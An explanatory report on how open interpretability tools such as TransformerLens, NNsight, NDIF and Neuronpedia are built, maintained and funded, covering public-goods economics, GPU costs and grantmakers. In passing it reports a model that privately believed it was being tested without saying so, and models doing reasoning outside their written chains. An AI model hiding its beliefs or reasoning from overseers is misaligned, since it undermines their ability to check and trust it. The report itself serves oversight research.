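# How to fund and govern open interpretability tools outside the leading AI companies

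## What open interpretability infrastructure is and why it is underfunded

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Open interpretability infrastructure consists of the code libraries, public websites, ready-made analysis tools and remote computing that researchers can use without working for the company that trained the model. Universities, small non-profits and individual programmers run much of it. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have private equivalents and also release some of their tools to the public. Researchers inside and outside these labs often work together. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT,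 Northeastern University and smaller organisations such as EleutherAI and Decode Research.

### What the researchers do

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of stages of arithmetic, called layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine the arithmetic. An interpretability researcher reads the activations, changes some of them, and sees how the output changes.

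Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*. They fed the unfinished sentence "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and set three neurons (single positions in the list of activations) in one layer to the value 10. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". Changing the activations showed that the model's answer depends on those neurons, whereas reading them could have shown only that the neurons tend to be active in certain sentences.

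Interpretability work needs direct access to a model while it runs. Anyone with a large enough computer can get that access to an open-weight model by downloading its parameters. With a closed model, only the developer and those it authorizes can inspect the parameters. Paying customers ordinarily see only the text they send and the text they receive.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to label. In its basic form an SAE takes a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make the following quantity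 small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of *f*)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises using many features at once, so most entries of *f* are zero for any given input, and the few nonzero ones are often easier to name. λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. An SAE fits one particular model, and usually one layer of it, so every new model requires new training.

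### Libraries, websites, trained tools and shared computing

The infrastructure has four tiers. Code libraries form the bottom tier. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain, loads more than 9,000 openly available language models and lets the user store, edit, remove or replace their activations during a run. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Nanda was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" and wrote the library. Its core features follow the interface of Garcon, which Anthropic built for its own researchers. NNsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, does a similar job for any network written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and can send the same experiment to a remote machine. SAELens, kept in researcher Joseph Bloom's repository, took over the sparse autoencoder (SAE) functions that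 TransformerLens dropped in version 2.0.

Public websites let researchers inspect models without writing code. The main one is Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 and runs it with support from Decode Research and others. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Visitors can search more than 50 million features, see which texts activate each one, and turn features up or down in a live model to see how its replies change.

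Trained tools are analysis models, such as SAEs, that someone has fitted to a particular AI model and released. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Shared inference services run one copy of a large model and let many researchers read and change its activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the leading example. Northeastern University runs it in partnership with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with money from the US National Science Foundation.

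A single project can draw on several of these. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved method for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers. They published the code, released the trained tools separately for download, and put an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the demonstration runs on an open-weight model from Alibaba.

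### Why the users do not pay

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else (non-rivalry) and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. The idea of non-rivalry is usually credited to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a good whose consumption by one individual "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave added the exclusion criterion a few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

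Samuelson also worked out how much of such a good a society should provide. A buyer of bread compares the price of a loaf with the benefit of that loaf to the buyer alone. Every user of a public good benefits from the same unit, so the benefits add up. With *n* users, provision should grow until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MBᵢ is the marginal benefit, meaning what one more unit is worth to user *i*, and MC is the marginal cost, meaning what that unit costs to produce.

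Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 research groups each gain $10,000 a year from a code library that costs $150,000 a year to maintain. The total gain is $400,000, which exceeds the cost by $250,000. If the groups split the bill equally, each would pay $3,750 and come out $6,250 ahead. But a group that paid for the library alone would lose $140,000, and a group that expects the others to pay does best by contributing nothing and keeping its full $10,000. If all 40 reason this way, nobody funds the library and the groups forgo the $250,000 surplus.

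That version treats the library as all or nothing, which real libraries seldom are. Suppose the library exists and another part-time maintainer would cost $75,000. Faster repairs would be worth $2,500 a year to each group, or $100,000 in total, so the hire is worthwhile under Samuelson's condition. If a further maintainer at the same price would add only $1,500 per group, or $60,000, the hiring should stop there. But no group would make even the first hire alone, because it would spend $75,000 to gain $2,500. Underfunding can therefore leave a tool that everyone uses with hardly anyone to repair it, and this is much harder to notice than the lack of a tool.

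If the users also included a frontier lab that would save $200,000 a year with the library, the lab would willingly pay the whole $150,000, and the 40 groups could use the library for free. The lab would still not pay for the extra maintainer unless its own gain exceeded $75,000, and it would have little reason to pay for features that only outsiders need. It could also build the tool and keep it private, as with Garcon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as a proprietary internal system. The public got the design idea, but Nanda then had to write the code again.

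People free-ride less than the theory predicts. In the standard experiment, each participant receives some money and secretly decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. A purely selfish player contributes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions typically lie between 40% and 60% of the ideal, then decline as the game repeats, though never to zero. Some players contribute out of fairness, and some people join collective efforts because they enjoy them. Neuronpedia benefited from such enjoyment. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that the first version included a pixel-art game in which volunteers wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what neurons in an old OpenAI model respond to, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how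 laboratories set budgets, so the percentages do not carry over. The decline over time is more suggestive, since goodwill may be enough to launch a tool but run short during the years of upkeep.

A funder who wants to close the gap will struggle to measure how much the tools are worth. Only the groups themselves could estimate the $10,000 in the example, and a group that expects to be billed in proportion to its answer has an incentive to give a low figure. Download counts are a poor measure of value. Public grants may displace less private funding than is commonly feared. Two studies of public radio found that each dollar of government money reduced private giving by only 12 to 19 cents.

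### Where fees are possible

Code comes closest to a textbook public good. Another copy of TransformerLens costs its maintainers nothing, and they have chosen to give it away. Charging for it would shut out users who cost nothing to serve, which is why the orthodox theory in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* treats exclusion from such a good as inefficient. Gemma Scope's files are just as easy to copy, although they lose value as researchers move on to newer models.

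Even here, maintainers' time is scarce, and time spent on one user's fault report or feature request is not available to the next user. Lin gives this as a reason for opening Neuronpedia's code in March 2025. Each collaboration with a research team had depended on the site's own engineers, and with the code public, researchers could build the parts they needed themselves. To prepare the release, the team had to put most major changes on hold for about two months.

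The graphics processors (GPUs) that run a hosted model can handle only so many experiments at once, so heavy use by one team slows down the others. The operator can also turn people away. NDIF asks users to register for a key before they can reach its models, and NDIF's *The Fabric* limits computing funded by the National Science Foundation to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF could therefore charge fees or set quotas, but it has chosen to charge nothing. NNsight, the underlying software, is free to everyone worldwide. Neuronpedia falls somewhere in between, because its stored pages cost very little to show to one more reader, while its live experiments need a running model.

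An interpretability group could sell computing time, which it can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay, and spend the surplus on free software. British lighthouses offer a precedent. Ships could see the light without paying, but they needed a port, and the ports collected light dues from them. However, a competitor that doesn't fund free software could charge less for computing time. NDIF's server code is public, so a rival could offer the same service without contributing to the software. Fees would also fall hardest on students and independent researchers, who have the fewest alternatives.

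### Inside or outside the labs

Who should run the tools is a separate question. A donor could pay a university to maintain a software library, or leave the work to the frontier labs and hope they share the results.

One argument for providing interpretability infrastructure outside the labs is that most researchers work outside them and struggle to use large models even when the weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by the end of that period. Size is an obvious obstacle, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, or at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte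 processors common in research clusters, before any experiment begins. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

The team that built NDIF also ran the survey, and its figures don't distinguish researchers who couldn't use a large model from those who didn't want one. In his note on TransformerLens, Nanda tells newcomers that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. So the 60.6% figure probably overstates the unmet demand. But hardware still limits anyone studying behaviour that only large models show.

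Credibility is another argument for maintaining these tools outside the leading AI companies. Anthropic developed Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for tendencies such as deception, and later handed it to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that its results would be "seen as neutral and credible". Petri examines behaviour, not internal computation, but the same reasoning applies to any tool whose results might embarrass the company that maintains it. Bau adds that businesses adapting a large model for their own products are reluctant to show their data to the model's developer, who may become a competitor, and would rather trust a host with no product to sell.

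Labs also change their research priorities for their own reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda had joined by then, announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to practical problems that suit its comparative advantage. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later, when *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a new emphasis on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both decisions may well be right, and neither team announced that it was withdrawing any public tool. But outside researchers who depend on a lab's software have no say in such decisions.

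The same two documents also support the opposing view, that labs can do this work better. Lindsey's reasons for the change concern Anthropic's own closed models. The company needs to find out why Claude misbehaved in particular incidents, and to catch problems that no longer show in the model's written reasoning, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Outsiders cannot do either job with the open tools, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models a key limitation of NDIF. A sceptical donor could add that the people closest to the strongest models will learn first which methods are worth keeping, and that outside groups risk maintaining tools for research the labs have already left. Open tools can also help an attacker look for a model's weak points.

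Labs also have the staff and computing power to invent methods and train large sets of tools, and their advantage here is hard to dispute. Much of what outsiders use comes from them. Of the nine releases that Neuronpedia featured on its home page in October 2026, seven came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme or Google DeepMind.

The commercial case for hosting and upkeep is much less clear. Neuronpedia carries models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI, and has added newer methods from the labs alongside its older SAEs. A company has little commercial reason to maintain such a service for its rivals' models. The labs' own researchers publish there, which suggests that they find an outside host useful even when they could build their own.

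## What it costs to keep the tools running

Keeping an interpretability tool usable takes computing power, storage, and staff to keep adapting it to new models and research methods. The mix of costs varies a lot. A code library runs on its users' machines, so nearly all of its budget goes to paying people. A service that hosts a large model can easily spend more on GPUs than on staff.

### Paying for TransformerLens

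After writing TransformerLens in 2022, Nanda moved on to other work. By early 2024 outside programmers had sent in fixes and additions that nobody had answered. At the end of March Joseph Bloom, who is credited as the library's co-author, asked Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background. He started part time in April. Within a month he had dealt with every waiting contribution and merged about 30, from around 20 people, but the separate list of bug reports and requests was still long.

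Users had also lost time because of the earlier, informal upkeep. Contributors had renamed parts of the library during version 1, so code written for version 1.0 might fail on version 1.17. Meyer adopted semantic versioning, a convention that allows changes that break users' code only in a new major version. Following it also takes work, because the maintainer has to keep old names working alongside the new ones.

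Meyer hoped to make the job full time for at least a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, reportedly gave him a $90,000 stipend in 2024. In 2025 he sought $30,000 on Manifund, a website where donors choose individual projects to fund, which would be enough for him to manage TransformerLens for the rest of the year. Of that, $10,000 would pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 would go to Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for two months and disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later wrote that full-time development was funded through the end of the year.

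A supporter of the appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's researchers and from the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The count leaves out private code and probably includes some abandoned projects. Spread over 500 repositories, $5,000 a month is $10 each, but the money had to come from a handful of donors.

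Meyer's figure of $10,000 for two months works out at $60,000 a year. *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026), from OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, puts the cost of one general-purpose developer at $140,000 to $160,000 a year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Meyer did not state his hours and an organisation's budget for a post usually covers more than the salary. But a funder who budgeted $60,000 a year would probably struggle to replace him.

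A small grant won't cover a post like that. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants totalling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. A year of developer time at OpenRefine's price would take about four grants of that size. OpenRefine's team also found that funders now favour clearly defined technical projects with milestones over long-term stewardship. Its developer's contract ended in February 2026, when the project had no active grant. Meyer's appeal suited the funders' preference because it asked donors to pay for a new component and promised any additional money to general support.

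The new component came out in version 3.0 on 17 April 2026. By then Meyer had needed to step back. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that he knew Meyer from a previous job, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson does not say who, if anyone, pays for his time. Meyer's announcement of full-time funding covered only 2025, so the library may no longer have a paid maintainer.

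### Supporting each new model

Maintainers spend much of their time keeping up with new models. A released model consists of its weights and code that specifies the order of the arithmetic. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, keeps a library with separate code for each architecture, or model design. Two architectures may have quite different names and arrangements for their parts in this code, so a researcher who wants the activations that enter the first layer has to find where each architecture's code computes them.

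Until version 3, TransformerLens avoided this problem by using its own single model implementation. To add an architecture, a programmer had to reproduce its arithmetic inside that implementation, convert the weights to fit, and check that the results matched Hugging Face's. Researchers could then write an experiment once and run it on every supported model. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` always gave them the activations entering the first layer.

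Maintaining this convenience took more work with every new model design. If a developer changed how a model normalised its activations or moved information between words, someone had to write that change into TransformerLens as well. A small mismatch could make an experiment give wrong results without any error message. When Meyer spoke to about a dozen users in 2024, missing models were among their most common complaints.

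Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps Hugging Face's code without changing it, so the model's arithmetic runs as its developer wrote it. A programmer writes one adapter for each architecture, and that adapter works for every model with the same architecture. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the adapter maps the original code onto a few standard components, such as attention and normalisation. The library then attaches hooks to those components, which are points where a researcher can read or change activations.

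Meyer reported "hypothetical" support for almost 5,000 models in the test version, compared with 200 in version 2. By the full release the figure was 9,000. The number of architectures grew far less, from roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0 to 48. That is about 190 models per architecture, so many of the models must be closely related. Someone who wants to study a really new design therefore benefits, but much less than the increase from 200 to 9,000 suggests.

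The change also took longer than the first donors paid for. Meyer expected two months of work to bring the new component to a test release, and Larson puts the whole effort at more than a year. The change also made work for some users. The old library adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse, for example by folding the scale factors of a normalisation step into the weights that follow it. Version 3 does not, so researchers who rely on the adjusted weights must switch on a compatibility mode. Old hook names still work, but Larson warns that these aliases have "a real maintenance cost" and may be removed in version 4.

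At release, the new version lacked the old option to split a model across several GPUs, which matters for any model too large for one. Support for Mamba, a design that differs from the usual transformer, was only a proof of concept. The project has since added 81 tests for Mamba models, according to the TransformerLens documentation, but its general benchmark still assumes a transformer and would need reworking to include Mamba models. An adapter takes less work than a rewrite, but someone still has to write it, test it and repair it when the underlying code changes.

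### Adapting to new methods

Research methods change even faster than the models. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, records the sequence. In March 2025 the site released four terabytes of data, largely built around SAEs. In June it added circuit tracing, which graphs how features in earlier layers influence later ones to produce a particular output. It added natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and in July it added the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. By October the site also had the J++ lens, Ayonrinde's improved version.

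Natural language autoencoders are the sharpest break with SAEs in what they cost to run. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair two language models. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone:

activations → text → reconstructed activations

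Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. It does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but the Anthropic team found that they became more informative as training went on. In a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Both language models in a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so the tool grows with that model. Suppose the model has 27 billion parameters and each layer passes on 5,000 activations. An SAE that splits those activations into 100,000 features needs two tables of 5,000 × 100,000 numbers, or about 1 billion parameters, while the two copies in a natural language autoencoder have 54 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the original model takes 54 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU. Adding the copy that writes descriptions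 brings the total to 108 GB, or two GPUs, and adding the other copy to check the reconstructions brings it to 162 GB, or three GPUs.

Other changes take very little work. The J++ lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey point out, it can replace the Jacobian lens without other changes. A site that already has the older lens needs to swap one file per layer and perhaps update a few explanations.

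Operators also tend to keep supporting old methods when they add new ones. Neuronpedia was still adding SAEs in May and June 2026, while already promoting natural language autoencoders. Researchers need the old tools to check published results, and some prefer them. Upkeep therefore grows with each new method unless the operator retires an old one.

Funders run some risk of paying for a large set of trained tools just as researchers lose interest in them. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to break a model into interpretable components and describe how they interact. SAEs and circuit tracing were built for that purpose, but by December 2026 the team had turned towards more immediate safety work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that made SAEs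 seem necessary, and that most neurons in current models can be understood without them. He calls this a working hypothesis, and one company's essay is weak grounds for abandoning SAEs. If he is right, though, researchers could avoid the cost of training a separate set of SAEs for each model.

Every method in this sequence, and Cammarata's alternative, still requires someone to run the model and read its activations, so investments in that shared step should last longer than investments in any one kind of trained tool. Neuronpedia made such an investment with interp-engine, which *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes as a single engine for all the site's production work, from SAE activations and circuit tracing to natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. It builds on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. vLLM ordinarily exposes only the residual stream,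 the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but Lin's engine offers 34 standard points for reading and changing activations, with the same names across architectures.

Lin reports that interp-engine handles over 40 times as much text as Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens on the same model, it was about 7 times faster. Hugging Face designed its library for breadth more than speed, and much of the gain probably comes from vLLM. With interp-engine, Neuronpedia can now host larger models and let each visitor run more experiments.

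### Whether AI coding agents lower the cost

Writing an adapter looks like a good job for an AI coding agent. The task is narrow, and the agent can copy from dozens of finished examples and compare the adapter's output with the original model's. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole step. Lin's team built interp-engine with AI assistance that he describes as carefully directed and validated.

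Neither project has published a comparison of hours or budgets with and without AI. Interp-engine is good evidence that a small team can now write an ambitious tool from scratch, but it is little help in estimating the cost of maintaining one for five years.

Checking the results is likely to remain expensive for longer than writing the code. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other engines, which people had been using for research. If agents produce many more adapters and contributions, maintainers will have more to check. They will also still have to talk to users and decide which old features to drop.

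Cheaper programming may also leave funders with more tools to support. TransformerLens, NNsight and interp-engine all give access to a model's activations, and each has its own conventions. Some overlap is useful, since comparing engines exposed the errors. A funder can reasonably expect the cost of supporting one more model to fall, but cutting a maintainer's budget before anyone has measured the saving would be premature.

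### Hosting a large model

AI agents do much less about the hardware bill. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter its weights take 810 GB, and since 810 ÷ 80 is slightly more than 10, they need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. That leaves just 70 GB for the activations and for the text that each user is processing. Data centres also commonly install GPUs in machines of eight, so in practice an operator would rent two machines with 16 GPUs. The yearly bill is

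number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × 8,760 hours

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running 16 GPUs for a year costs 16 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $280,320. Each extra dollar on the hourly price adds about $140,000. If 20 research groups each rented their own 16 GPUs all year, they would together spend $5.6 million. If they shared one set, each would pay $14,016. Hiring an engineer at $150,000 a year to maintain the service would add $7,500 to each group's share.

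| Model and precision | Weights | GPUs in practice | Yearly bill at $2 per GPU-hour | Share for each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 810 GB | 16 | $280,320 | $14,016 |
| 405 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 405 GB | 8 | $140,160 | $7,008 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 32 | $560,640 | $28,032 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 16 | $280,320 | $14,016 |

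The trillion-parameter rows are included because open models have grown. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that Hugging Face's library added Mistral Large 4, a model of that size from the French company Mistral, in October 2026. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the memory needed, but it also rounds the weights, which slightly changes the activations. This may be harmless in a demonstration but unacceptable when trying to reproduce an exact result. Using GPUs with more memory reduces the number needed, but each one usually costs more.

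Sharing does not save money for everyone. A group that could rent all 16 GPUs only when it needed them would pay $32 an hour and reach its $14,016 share after 438 hours, or just over eight hours a week. A group that runs one intensive experiment a year would do better to rent. But most exploratory work is intermittent. A researcher runs something for two minutes, thinks about it for an hour and tries again, and a group renting its own machine pays $32 an hour even while it is idle. A shared inference service such as NDIF can run other people's experiments during that time.

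The argument depends heavily on 20 groups sharing the bill. If only five use the service regularly, each group's share rises to $56,064. The operator could then load the model only at set hours or host a smaller one. Faster software such as interp-engine lets more people share the same GPUs, which lowers the cost of each experiment, but it can't reduce the yearly bill much when the size of the weights determines how many GPUs are needed.

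Storage is cheap by comparison. Neuronpedia holds roughly five terabytes, which would cost $1,200 a year to archive at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. A searchable database would cost more, and downloads add to the expense. At nine cents per gigabyte, three downloads of the whole collection would cost $1,350, more than archiving it for a year.

Producing the data is more expensive. In an application on Manifund, Neuronpedia's team planned to make 40 million feature dashboards for the SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Each dashboard is a page showing the texts that activate a feature. The team would also ask a language model to suggest a label for every feature, and would spend all the money on computing. At that scale, each tenth of a cent per feature adds $40,000. Like the SAEs, the dashboards are specific to Gemma 2, so much of the work has to be repeated for the next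 family of models.

### Losing maintainers

Decode Research, which was set up to build infrastructure for AI safety research, lost two of its three early team members, Bloom and Curt Tigges, within a short time. Bloom now runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The third early member was Neuronpedia's Johnny Lin. Nanda wrote on Manifund that he was sad to see Tigges go, because Tigges had been the main member with a research background. Nanda considered Lin an outstanding engineer but thought the organisation also needed a researcher.

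He asked David Chanin to apply for a grant and funded the application in full. Chanin had studied feature absorption, a fault in SAEs in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Someone who searches for the broad feature on a site like Neuronpedia will miss those cases. An engineer without research experience could easily build a fast, attractive page that hides the problem.

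Neither Bloom nor Nanda attributes these departures to pay, and leading a government research team is clearly attractive for other reasons. But grants can still pay much less than companies do. The *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* describe a common rule of offering a grantee, especially a new and unproven one, roughly 70% of the expected industry salary. Under that rule, someone who could earn $200,000 at a company would give up about $60,000 a year to stay.

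A reader of those recommendations asked why the fund did not match academic pay instead. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund cannot offer, so it has to compete mostly on pay. This applies even more strongly to maintainers, because users notice their work mainly when it goes wrong and their grants may run for two months at a time.

A departure is seldom a total loss for the public. Bloom still works on the oversight of AI systems, and may do more good at the institute than he could have done at Decode Research. But his departure hurt the tools, and it affected several parts of the infrastructure because he had co-written TransformerLens, found its next maintainer and hosted SAELens in his own code repository.

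The replacements all came through personal contacts. Bloom happened to be talking to Meyer, Meyer introduced a former colleague to the project, and Nanda approached Chanin. This approach is quick and has worked so far, but it depends on a few well-connected people staying interested. Larson's handover went smoothly partly because he contributed alongside Meyer for several months before taking charge. A funder could pay for such an overlap. At the rate in Meyer's 2025 appeal, a second maintainer would cost $15,000 for three months.

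## Philanthropic grants

A project that needs $15,000 to train a second maintainer will most likely ask a donor concerned with AI safety. These donors range from researchers who give away a few thousand dollars at a time to Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025, across causes that include global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety.

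### From application to renewal

A small project can apply for a grant or be invited to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund both take applications from the public. Manifund also gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend at their own discretion, and they can approach a project before it applies. Nanda, a regrantor, suggested that Decode Research apply for the computing it needed to make the Gemma Scope dashboards, and the proposal describes the amount as already agreed.

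A regrantor decides alone, whereas at the Long-Term Future Fund a primary investigator studies the application and the managers may put it to a vote. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a close case involving Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that looks after about 15 websites and other shared resources for AI safety. It asked for a year's pay for slightly more than one person to build and maintain them. The primary investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who examined it closely were not convinced. The fund approved the grant and paid $99,330. The managers generally lean towards funding a project when one of them is very excited and the others are neutral.

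The fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19%) in those 11 months. Bergal and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 37% for the previous 16 months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a more elaborate review process. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, specified how much he valued deferring to each evaluator. Software combined these judgements into suggested grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

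Suppose an evaluator expects the first $100,000 given to a code library to do 10 units of good per dollar, because it keeps the library working, and any further money to do only 4. A rival project would do 6 units per dollar, however large the grant. With $150,000 to divide, the evaluator should give the library $100,000 and the rival $50,000. Such estimates can therefore favour a modest grant for upkeep over a larger one for something new, provided the evaluators know what would break without that upkeep.

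Small projects often have no charity of their own to receive a grant, so they use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds the money for them. Ashgro is the fiscal sponsor for Neuronpedia, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025).

Reporting is usually light. When one early grant to Neuronpedia was about to end, Lin posted the project on a public forum instead of writing the final report the funder had requested. Austin Chen of Manifund supported Decode's dashboard proposal but called it "a bit sparse" and asked the team to publish the results and link to them. Lin replied that he had worried about revealing details Google DeepMind might want to keep private, then added more information.

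Grantees may have to go through much of this again every few months to renew their funding. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the interpretability researcher Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. His team's work on SAEs was among the first to find interpretable features in language models, so the fund stayed with a successful project. But each renewal also depends on how much money the fund has at the time. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard for a grant rose several times until about September 2023, partly because the fund was short of cash, and then fell again. A maintainer whose grant ended that September would have faced a higher standard than one who applied six months later, for reasons unrelated to the tool.

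### Speed, size and term

| Source of money | Speed | Size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors | Under a week when necessary | Usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Often a single task or a few months' work |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Median reply in 29 days, 2022 to April 2023 | Average about $38,000, 2023–24 | Often six months or a year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One main round in 2025, with some money paid earlier | $15,950 to about $2 million in 2025 | General support |
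| Coefficient Giving | Six weeks for its grant to Resolution | $36 million for Redwood Research, up to $160 million for Resolution | Varies by grant |

The Coefficient row shows what the foundation can do for a large organisation it wants to fund, but the team behind a small tool project shouldn't expect the same. The table omits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), another pooled fund, because the public accounts of its support for Neuronpedia give no date, amount or term.

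A year of one maintainer's time costs somewhere between Meyer's $90,000 stipend and OpenRefine's $160,000, which is too much for some funders and too little for others. Manifund's regrantors seldom give more than $50,000, and Longview, which advises larger donors, rarely considers a grant below $200,000. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund can both make grants between those amounts. If they decline, the maintainer has to combine several small grants, each with its own proposal and end date.

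Regrantors who make small grants know people in their own field and can act on that knowledge immediately, which a foundation would find hard to copy. Manifund argues that someone's first $100,000 of grants, spent on the best opportunities they know of, will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible for finding new people. Regranting is less useful for a maintainer who needs the same salary every year, since the regrantor's own budget may not be renewed.

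### How Neuronpedia raised its money

Lin built a working version of Neuronpedia before he asked anyone for money. In July 2023 Chen gave him $2,500 from his own regranting budget as a retroactive grant, for work already done. Chen guessed that the three to four weeks of engineering would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market, so the grant covered at most a quarter of that. On Neuronpedia's Manifund page, Chen praised the quality of the site and Lin's record of releasing useful apps, but admitted he had only a weak sense of whether a game about labelling neurons would help AI safety. Lin later dropped the game, so Chen's good judgment of the developer mattered more than the original idea.

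Lin also received $25,000 that year from a funder listed on the same page only as "EV". This may be the three-month grant from an effective altruism fund that he mentions in his forum post about the finished game. That grant supported his work on the game, but he also spent his own savings on servers and other bills.

By 9 February 2024 all the grants had run out and Lin was funding the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job from programming to looking for grants. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, budgeting $90,000 for taxes, $36,000 to $60,000 for servers, $36,000 for contractors and other help, and $60,000 to $84,000 for his living costs. He thought this was close to the minimum needed to keep the site going, while $500,000 would have let him delegate much of the work. The server budget was modest because the site then ran GPT-2 Small, which is small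 enough to run without GPUs.

The Long-Term Future Fund then gave Lin a year of funding. According to Neuronpedia's announcement, which does not give the sum, Lin worked full time on engineering and design, Bloom helped to set the direction, and together they turned Neuronpedia from a game into a research platform that hosted SAEs. Bloom had received a separate $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023 for six months of independent research. According to Manifund, his uses of the money included releasing SAELens and working with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. The grant therefore supported the release of a library that has needed maintenance ever since, as well as Bloom's own research.

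Manifund names OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as later donors to Neuronpedia, but doesn't say how much they gave or what the money was for. Decode Research does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for 2025, so the fund's donation probably came from another round.

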